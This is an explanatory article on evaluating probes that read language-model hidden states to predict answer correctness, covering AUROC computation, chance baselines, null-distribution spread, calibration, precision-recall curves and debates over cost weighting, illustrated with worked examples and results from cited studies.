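# Evaluating probes that detect whether a language model's output is correct: AUROC, chance baselines and recovered performance

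## What a correctness probe is and what its evaluation must show

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and produces a single score for how likely the model's output is to be correct. Running the probe takes less work than checking the answer by running code, looking up a fact or generating more samples. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to stop a reasoning model as soon as one of its intermediate answers scored above a cutoff. The model then wrote about 24% fewer tokens, with almost no change in accuracy (88.2% against 88.6%).

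Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Scores unrelated to correctness give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every correct output above every incorrect one give 1. To interpret a probe's AUROC, readers need to know which activations the probe used, at what point in the answer they were taken, and what AUROC a simpler method would have achieved on the same questions.

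### Hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,600 hidden states, any of which could be a probe's input.

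The position matters because each position in these models can take in information only from itself and earlier positions, as *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability tools to non-experts, describes. So the hidden state at the last token of a question can depend on the whole question but not on the answer, while the hidden state at the last token of the answer can depend on both.

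### From a hidden state to a score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. "Linear" means that the probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The most common version is logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

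$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for the correct outputs in the training data and near 0 for the incorrect ones. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, weights $(0.5, 1)$ and $b = 0.3$, the sum is $1 - 1 + 0.3 = 0.3$ and the score is 0.57.

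In practice, probes usually also need standardised inputs and a penalty on large weights. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) first subtract each dimension's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation, which stops dimensions with large raw values from dominating the fit. Most researchers also add the weight penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with 2,560 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit the labels perfectly even if they are unrelated to the hidden states.

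The alternative is the difference-in-means direction, which needs no fitting procedure at all. Average the hidden states of the correct outputs to get $\mu_{\text{true}}$, average those of the incorrect outputs to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and take the vector that points from one average to the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

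Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are $(4, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, then $w = (3, 4)$, its length is 5 and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A new hidden state $(3.5, 3)$ differs from the midpoint by $(1, 2)$ and scores $(3 + 8)/5 = 2.2$. The score doesn't need to be a probability, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues for the simpler method, the difference in means, over logistic regression. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. The resulting weights separate the classes well but no longer point along the truth direction, whereas the difference in means still does. The tilt is useful for classifying data that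 resemble the training data, so Marks and Tegmark restore it for that purpose by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives linear discriminant analysis.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested logistic and difference-in-means probes on medical exam questions with four models. When the writing style of the questions changed, the logistic probe lost 0.095 AUROC on average and the difference-in-means probe lost 0.075. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gained only 0.037 AUROC.

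With any method, a successful probe shows that the information is there to extract. It does not show whether the model relies on that information when it produces its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises this caveat about probing in general.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's hidden state at the end of a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The study is a good worked example because it covers every stage of a probe evaluation and includes a poor result.

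The questions included 60,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, three sets built from public tables (which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event), 6,000 simple sums, and about 8,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Multiple-choice questions were avoided because a model can get them right by luck. The questions were meant to be of medium difficulty, so that there would be plenty of both correct and incorrect answers.

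Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then answered the questions at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so each question got one answer. The researchers graded each answer 1 or 0 against the reference, counting "I don't know" as wrong. They also saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, at every second layer for the small models and every fourth for the large ones. To fit the probe, they computed two averages and subtracted one from the other.

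The team set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions solely for choosing which layer to probe. Trying many layers and reporting the best test score would inflate the result, because the top score is partly luck. They fitted the direction on two thirds of these questions and scored it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been scored once, then kept the layer with the best average. The chosen layers ranged from 14 out of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For the final scores, they split the rest of TriviaQA into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They also tested the same direction on the other datasets without retraining.

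Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, handled the same problem with less data, only 444 programming tasks. He split the tasks into training and test sets 50 times and used cross-validation within each training set to pick the layer and the weight penalty. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. With so few tasks, the choice of layer depends a good deal on which tasks land in the training set.

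The *No Answer Needed* directions, all trained on TriviaQA, gave these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.758 | 0.804 | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.826 |
| Notable people | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.825 | 0.708 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.732 | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
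| Simple sums | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.835 |
| Olympic medals | 0.645 | 0.586 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.770 |
| GSM8K | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.552 | 0.499 |

The team compared these with two predictors that use no hidden states: the model's own stated confidence (0 to 100%) and an "assessor", a classifier that works from a separate embedding model's representation of the question. On TriviaQA itself, the gradient-boosted assessor scored 0.834 to 0.898 and beat the direction for all six models. The assessor did much worse on the other datasets. Excluding GSM8K, the direction came first in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and new dataset. In the other two, stated confidence came first for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, with 0.913, and the assessor came first for Qwen on Olympic medals, with 0.622. The Qwen result contradicts Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues'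 description of the direction as the strongest method on medals.

The probe did worst on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601, and the baselines did no better. It did well on arithmetic questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", but GSM8K problems take several steps. The hidden states still contain some information about correctness on these problems, since a direction fitted on GSM8K itself classified answers with 65 to 67% accuracy. The TriviaQA direction reached only about 50%, so it doesn't transfer from trivia to word problems.

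The labels may also be part of the explanation. The six models in *No Answer Needed* got only 10.7% to 44.3% of GSM8K problems right. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a 2.6-billion-parameter model with 448 tokens to write in got 94.2% of its parseable answers to GSM8K problems right. The six models presumably answered with little or no working. If so, the probe had to predict whether they could solve a problem that way, which is different from predicting whether they could solve it at all.

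### Before the answer or after it

In *No Answer Needed*, the probe predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Many other probes detect errors in a finished answer. Zhang and colleagues probe the last token of each stretch of reasoning that ends in an intermediate answer. Mishra and colleagues give the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is medically correct, and probe the hidden state at the end of that prompt.

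A probe that reads only the question gives each question one score, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one sampled for the same question. It can only pick up on features such as how hard the question is or how familiar the topic is. A detection probe also reads the answer, so it can respond to the specific mistake. Some probes read positions in between. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares probes at the first token of a response, the first and last tokens of the code in it, and the last token overall.

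A probe that seems to predict whether an answer will be correct may instead be checking an answer the model has already written. Kirin had described an earlier version of his probe as "strictly pre-answer" because it read only the text before the line marked as the final answer. He later found that in 871 of 1,557 answers to logic puzzles (56%), that text already stated the correct conclusion. He reran the test on the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model assigned to its own tokens, although question difficulty may explain part of the gap.

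Goel and colleagues found that a probe that detects errors almost perfectly may be useless for predicting whether the model will recover from them. They took multi-step arithmetic chains, silently replaced one earlier result with a wrong number, and trained a probe to tell corrupted chains from clean ones. Its AUROC was above 0.98 on all five model variants. When they used the same probe's score to separate corrupted chains that ended in a wrong final answer from those where the model recovered, the AUROC fell to near chance. They had trained the probe to detect corruption, so this doesn't prove that the hidden states contain no information about recovery. But it does show that an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which event the labels record.

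### Three questions for the evaluation

An evaluation must show that the probe beats chance. Mishra and colleagues checked their procedure by training probes on shuffled correctness labels, which removes any real link between hidden states and labels. These probes averaged 0.488, about chance level.

An evaluation of a correctness probe must show whether the probe beats simpler predictors. Di Cicco's probe predicted whether code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, where chance is 0.5. Prompt length alone achieved 0.657, so part of the probe's improvement over chance doesn't require access to the model's internals.

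To measure how much performance remains when a probe sees less, we compare it with the full probe, which sees the complete input under study, such as a whole hidden state or a whole answer. A reduced input is a restricted version of that input.

One way to reduce a probe is to use fewer neurons. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes to detect false answers to medical questions, first using all the neurons in one layer's feed-forward block and then a random 500 of them. For the model BioMistral-7B, the full probe scored 0.769 and the 500-neuron probe scored 0.807. The smaller probe scored higher in all four models they tested, so the full probe's score is a reference point but isn't guaranteed to be the maximum.

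Another way is to stop at earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues moved their probe back from the end of each stretch of reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 79% and was 5 points lower when the probe was applied 95% of the way through, 10 points lower at the halfway mark and 14 points lower at 10%. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in that dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" might have done nearly as well as the best probe. This is a good reason to prefer AUROC for this kind of comparison.

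The input can also be reduced to features of the text, with no hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave a classifier eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears. The classifier scored 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. The team had decided beforehand that a probe would need a lead of 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one fell short. For the larger model, the classifier kept 95% of the probe's score, but most of that 95% is the 0.5 that a score unrelated to correctness would get.

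## How AUROC is computed and what it leaves out

A score unrelated to correctness gets an AUROC of about 0.5. To see why, suppose a user accepts every output that scores at or above some cutoff and rejects the rest. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs accepted.

Take eight outputs. The three correct ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five incorrect ones score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the cutoff one score at a time gives these rates:

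| Cutoff | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins the points obtained by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each cutoff. AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the area is 0.067 for the first fifth of the width, 0.133 for the second, 0.167 for the third, where the curve slopes, and 0.4 for the last two fifths, for a total of 0.767. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the two rates tend to be equal at every cutoff, so the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is near 0.5.

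### Counting pairs

The same number comes from comparing outputs two at a time. Each incorrect output takes up one fifth of the plot's width, and the height of the curve over that strip is the share of correct outputs that outrank it. Adding up the strips therefore gives the share of all correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct output scores higher. There are 15 pairs in the example. The output at 0.9 wins all five of its comparisons and the one at 0.7 wins four. The one at 0.4 wins two and ties one, which counts as half. That makes 11.5 out of 15, or 0.767 again. In general, with $n_1$ correct outputs scoring $s_i$ and $n_0$ incorrect outputs scoring $s_j$,

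$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who already used ROC curves but mostly judged them by eye. They also noted that the pair count is the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians had long used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. In their example, a reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing the ratings in all 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan gives 0.893, which equals the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. The proof does not depend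 on the shape of the two score distributions.

With only five rating levels, many pairs tie, 310 of them in that data. The AUROC would be 0.841 if every tie counted as a loss and 0.946 if every tie counted as a win. Counting each tie as half a point gives the average result of breaking ties by coin flip. Software that instead breaks ties by the order of rows in a file can return any value in that range.

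AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring positive scores or taking their logarithm doesn't change it. It is also the same for detecting correct outputs as for detecting errors, as long as the user reverses the order of the scores when swapping the classes, because each correct output is still paired with each incorrect one.

### Verdicts and probabilities

Researchers often compare a probe with the model's own opinion, by asking it whether its answer is correct. If they record only the word "yes" or "no", every output has one of two scores and most of the ranking disappears into ties. Write $a$ for the share of correct outputs that get a "yes" and $b$ for the share of incorrect outputs that get a "no". The correct output wins a pair with probability $ab$ and ties with probability $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$, so

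$$\text{AUROC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

This is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. In the eight-output example, answering "yes" for every score above 0.5 classifies two of the three correct outputs and three of the five incorrect ones correctly, for an AUROC of 0.633. The graded scores reach 0.767 with the same underlying judgment because they contain information that the yes/no answers discard.

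To measure how much this matters for real models, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve maths problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, then judge their own answers. They took three scores from the same judging prompt: the yes/no verdict, the probability of "yes" (the probability on "yes" tokens divided by the total on "yes" and "no" tokens), and the output of a probe on the model's attention-head activations at the position of the verdict.

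| Model and problems | Verdict | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC is 0.276 higher than the verdict's but 0.015 lower than that of the probability of "yes", a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A paper that used the verdict as its baseline would have reported a large advantage for hidden states that comes entirely from comparing a graded score with a binary one. In the other five cases, the probe leads the probability of "yes" by 0.030 to 0.169, compared with 0.176 to 0.343 against the verdict.

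The probability of "yes" is also easy to get. Gulati and Wunder recomputed it from only the 20 most likely tokens, which is typically all that a commercial API returns, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. Rounding does need care. For Gemma on GSM8K, 1,270 of the 1,319 probabilities were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1, so much of the ranking depends on differences like 0.991 versus 0.998. Saving those probabilities to two decimals would create many ties.

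### Class imbalance

Papers on correctness probes often give robustness to class imbalance as a reason for using AUROC. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, call it "invariant to class imbalance" and therefore reliable for comparing models with different error rates. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, chose it for legal predictions because the mix of right and wrong responses was "heavily skewed". However, their three models got 54% to 61% of the test cases right, which is close to an even split.

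The claim is partly right, because the expected AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If every incorrect output in the eight-output example appeared ten times, the correct outputs would win 115 of 150 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.767.

That condition often fails between models. Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect faulty tool calls, where a language model calls an outside function with, say, a wrong argument. They ran 18 models on the same 750 tasks and left out those with too many errors. To check whether accuracy explained the results, they compared nine models of around 8 billion parameters. They found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy and its probe's AUROC ($R^2$ of 0.005), though accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 88.8%. They also noted that two larger models, phi-4 and CoALM-70B, had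 AUROCs roughly 0.08 higher despite being only about 85% accurate.

But about half of phi-4's errors and a third of CoALM-70B's were syntax errors, meaning output that a program can't parse. These are larger shares than for any other model in the probe analysis. Broken syntax is probably easier to detect than a plausible wrong value. If so, some of the 0.08 reflects the mix of errors rather than the size of the model.

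The base rate also affects how noisy an AUROC is. Yeats and colleagues tested each probe on 30% of the tasks, or 225 calls. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, got 8.8% of its calls wrong, which leaves about 20 errors in the test set. If one of these errors moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.05.

The biggest effect is on alarms. Suppose a probe catches 80% of errors and also flags 20% of correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs with 500 errors, it raises 400 true alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real errors) is 80%. Out of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, it raises 40 true alarms and 190 false ones, and precision drops to 17%. The two rates, and with them the point on the ROC curve, are identical in both cases. With base rate $\pi$,

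$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, now with errors as the positive class.

Most of the tool-call probes had AUROCs above 0.80. But to catch 90% of the errors, the probes on 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls on average, and those on the 8-billion-parameter models flagged 50 to 60%. If one call in ten is wrong, which is roughly the larger models' error rate, a 34% false positive rate means that 77% of the flagged calls are correct.

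### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve shows this problem directly. It plots precision against recall (the true positive rate) as the cutoff moves. Chance level for the area under it is the base rate of errors instead of 0.5. A score unrelated to correctness flags errors and correct outputs at the same rate, so at any cutoff, the expected share of errors among the flagged outputs equals their share in the test set.

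This makes raw values hard to compare across test sets. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, the probes for Gemma on GSM8K and Llama on MATH have similar AUROCs, 0.879 and 0.865. Their average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.498 for Gemma and 0.867 for Llama. The gap arises largely because only 6.1% of Gemma's answers are wrong, compared with 49.4% of Llama's.

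Yeats and colleagues correct for this by dividing the area by the base rate, so that chance becomes 1. This reverses the order, with Gemma's probe scoring 8.2 and Llama's 1.8. But the division creates a new problem, because the highest possible score is now 1 divided by the base rate. A perfect ranking would score 16 for Gemma's probe but only 2.0 for Llama's.

The tool-call results need the same caution. Yeats and colleagues report a normalised area above 3.5 for most models, and about 2 higher for the 70-billion-parameter group than for the small one. The larger models also make fewer errors, 11.3% on average against 14.6%, which raises the maximum possible area from about 6.8 to 8.8. So part of the reported gain would appear even if both groups of probes came equally close to their maximum. The AUROC gap of about 0.06 between the groups isn't affected by this change in the maximum, so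 it is better evidence that size helps.

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 70% of the outputs that score 0.7 are correct. AUROC does not measure calibration. Suppose four correct outputs score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and four incorrect ones score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. Every correct output outranks every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. Read as probabilities, the scores imply that 95.5% of the outputs are correct, but only half are. A user who accepts every output that scores above 0.5 would accept all eight. If all eight outputs scored 0.5 instead, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for this set, but AUROC would be only 0.5.

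Mishra and colleagues found the first kind of failure in their medical probes. On questions in the style they were trained on, the probes had AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.802, but the average calibration error across all models and writing styles was 0.341. To compute this error, they sorted the scores into ten equal-width bins and averaged the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct statements. Platt scaling, a common fix, uses a separate set of labelled examples to fit a logistic curve from raw scores to probabilities. It cut the error to 0.135, still far above the 0.05 that people usually consider well calibrated. Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order.

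Some of the miscalibration in probes comes from how they are trained. Errors are often rare, so researchers train the probe as if both classes were equally common, by repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight. This shifts the scores towards what they would be if half the outputs were wrong. Gulati and Wunder trained their probe this way and therefore report no calibration figures, since they use it only to rank answers.

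AUROC doesn't show how a detector will perform at a particular cutoff, which is a serious gap for anyone who has to set one. Santra and colleagues trained detectors on the same middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B for two legal tasks, predicting Indian appeal decisions and predicting violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. The AUROCs on held-out training cases were close, at 0.753 and 0.772. But when the detectors made yes/no decisions on the test cases, the one for Indian appeals flagged 6% of the model's errors and 3% of its correct answers, while the one for human rights flagged 79% of the errors and 57% of the correct answers.

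### Averaging over all cutoffs

Even as a measure of ranking, AUROC gives the same weight to parts of the ranking that a user may never need. Gulati and Wunder make this precise for a team that can review only a fixed fraction of answers and picks those with the lowest scores. With an error rate $\pi$, the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible budget from 0 to 100%, is

$$\text{average recall} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

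This average gives a budget of 80% the same weight as a budget of 5%, although hardly anyone would review 80% of a model's answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, the average is 0.829 for the probe and 0.843 for the probability of "yes". But with a budget of 5%, or 66 answers, the probe caught 43 of the 107 errors while the probability of "yes" caught 33, a lead that was gone at 20%. The two ROC curves cross, so the better score depends on how many answers the team can check.

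Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, mentions crossing curves as a known weakness and then makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that AUROC, when treated as an average of a classifier's performance across misclassification costs, weights those costs differently for different classifiers. This is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and comparing the numbers.

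The argument, as Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reconstruct it, starts from the loss at a cutoff $t$. Translated to correctness probes, let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of incorrect and correct outputs, and let $F_0(t)$ and $F_1(t)$ be the shares of each class that score at or below $t$ and so get rejected. Let $c$ be the cost of missing an error as a fraction of the two costs combined. Then

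$$\text{loss}(t, c) = 2\left[c\,\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(t)) + (1-c)\,\pi_1\,F_1(t)\right]$$

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, for each $c$, the best cutoff is the score at which the fraction of correct outputs equals $c$. Each cutoff is therefore best for one value of $c$, but which value depends on the probe's score distributions. Hand then averages the loss over cutoffs, weighting each by how many outputs have that score, and gets $4\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUROC})$. So AUROC corresponds to an average loss, but the probe determines which values of $c$ go into the average.

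Two invented probes make this concrete. Both rank 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, and both have an AUROC of 0.75:

- Probe A gives 25 of the errors the lowest scores and can't tell the other 75 outputs apart.
- Probe B gives 25 of the correct outputs the highest scores and can't tell the other 75 apart.

In A's undivided group, two thirds of the outputs are correct. Three quarters of the weight in A's average therefore falls on $c = 2/3$, where missing an error counts twice as much as rejecting a correct output. In B's undivided group, one third are correct, so three quarters of the weight falls on $c = 1/3$, where rejecting a correct output counts twice as much as missing an error. The remaining quarter falls on $c = 0$ for A and $c = 1$ for B. Both average losses are 0.25, but they measure different things because they are averaged over different values of $c$.

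If a missed error carries a penalty of 9 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, the best option with A is to reject everything, for a total penalty of 50. With B, rejecting the undivided group catches every error, for a total of 25. If the two penalties are swapped, the lowest total is 25 with A and 50 with B. A and B have the same AUROC, but in each case the total penalty with one is twice that with the other.

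Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights costs by the same bell-shaped curve, centred on equal costs, for every classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) say it has been widely adopted, and they answer users' questions about how to interpret it and choose the weighting.

Flach and colleagues reply that the objection only applies to one reading of AUROC. The probability that a correct output outranks an incorrect one means the same thing for every classifier. They also show that AUROC can be a consistent average loss if we drop Hand's assumption that users always find the best cutoff. Draw the cost $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and separately set the cutoff at the score of a randomly chosen output. The expected loss is then

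$$2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi_0^2 + \pi_1^2}{2}$$

and the rule for drawing costs and cutoffs is the same for all classifiers. Averaging over $c$ turns the loss into the ordinary error rate, so this is just the error rate at a randomly placed cutoff. For the eight outputs at the start of the section it comes to 0.375, or three mistakes out of eight on average.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it is strange to design a measure for a user who ignores costs when picking cutoffs. Flach and colleagues answer that the perfectly informed user is also unrealistic, since the best cutoff on validation data may be poor on new data. Results from correctness probes give this answer some support. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best cutoff varied between 0.04 and 1.00 depending on the writing style of the questions. For readers who want to assume optimal cutoffs, Flach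 and colleagues recommend the expected loss with all values of $c$ weighted equally, which they consider simpler than the H-measure.

Neither of these alternatives distinguishes probe A from probe B, because both treat missed errors and false alarms symmetrically, and A does as well at one end of the range of relative weights as B does at the other. A hospital that knows a missed error is nine times worse than a false alarm has to compute each probe's loss at that ratio.

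## When 0.5 is the right chance baseline

Scores unrelated to correctness have an expected AUROC of 0.5, provided the researchers settled every detail of the probe, including its weights, its layer and whether a high score means "correct" or "incorrect", before they looked at the test labels. If the test labels influenced any of these choices, an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.6 may be no better than chance.

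AUROC is the average result of comparing each correct output's score with each incorrect output's score. A comparison counts as 1 if the correct output scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and 0.5 if the two tie. If scores and labels are unrelated, the correct output is as likely to score higher as lower, so the expected value of each comparison is 0.5. The expected AUROC is therefore also 0.5, whatever the base rate and however many scores tie.

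### How far chance results spread

Uninformative scores can still give an AUROC well away from 0.5 on a single test set. In the ROC curve example, three of the eight outputs were correct, and the AUROC was 0.767. There are 56 ways to pick three outputs out of eight, and if the scores contain no information, each set is equally likely to be the correct three. Eight of the 56 sets give an AUROC of 0.767 or more, so uninformative scores would do this well one time in seven. The 56 AUROCs form the null distribution, the spread of results that the evaluation would produce if there were no signal.

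Nobody can list every possibility for a large test set, but without ties there is a formula for the spread. Rank all $N = n_1 + n_0$ outputs from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank $N$), and let $R$ be the sum of the correct outputs' ranks. If the correct outputs had the lowest $n_1$ scores, $R$ would be $n_1(n_1+1)/2$, and each incorrect output that a correct one overtakes adds 1. So

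$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

When there is no signal, the correct outputs occupy a random set of $n_1$ ranks. The sum of $n_1$ numbers drawn without replacement from 1 to $N$ has variance $n_1 n_0 (N+1)/12$. Dividing by $(n_1 n_0)^2$ and taking the square root gives

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

About 95% of chance results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5:

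| Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | SD | Range of 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 12 | 188 | 0.086 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.042 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The test set with 12 correct outputs is twice as large as the one with 50 of each, but its spread is wider because every comparison involves one of the same 12 outputs. Ties make the spread narrower. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, the standard deviation falls from 0.058 to 0.050 if the scores are yes/no verdicts and half are "yes". The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but answers to the same question usually aren't.

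Small test sets are common in this field. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict whether a model would solve a reasoning problem. Each combination of model and benchmark had 200 problems, 40 of which went into the test set. When the models answered directly, they solved 34.2% of the problems on average. A typical test set would then have 14 correct and 26 incorrect outputs, and chance AUROCs would range from 0.31 to 0.69.

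Vera checked the procedure in two ways. Giving every output the same score produced an AUROC of 0.5, and probes retrained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. The first check can only reveal a bug in the AUROC code, because a constant score ties every pair. The second is more useful because it could reveal a leak between training and test data. But it doesn't narrow the spread of chance scores, and a probe that scored 0.65 on 40 problems would still be within the range of chance.

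### AUROCs below 0.5

Noise is the simplest explanation for an AUROC below 0.5. With 12 correct and 188 incorrect outputs, an AUROC of 0.4 is only 1.2 standard deviations below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The sign of the score may also be reversed. If a high score means "correct" in the probe's output but "incorrect" in the evaluation code, a real AUROC of 0.8 comes out as 0.2. This mistake is easy to make when detectors follow different conventions. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared probes with commercial-style guard models that flag unsafe text. They studied whether a text describes a breach of a written rule, such as a data protection law, rather than whether a model's answer is correct. A high score meant "compliant" for their probe but "violation" for the guard models. They checked every AUROC against a reference implementation,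 which caught one reversed sign during development.

The third possibility is that the scores are informative but their relation to the labels has changed. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a direction that separates true from false affirmative statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The researcher supplied these statements, so the labels record whether a given text is true rather than whether a model's output is correct. The AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated statements.

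Reversing the sign would turn 0.079 into 0.921, so the direction is also very informative about negated statements. But users can only exploit this if they know the relation has flipped, which requires labels from the new data or another way to recognise negated statements. A correctness probe could fail in the same way, for example if it relied on answer length and longer answers were right on one benchmark but wrong on another.

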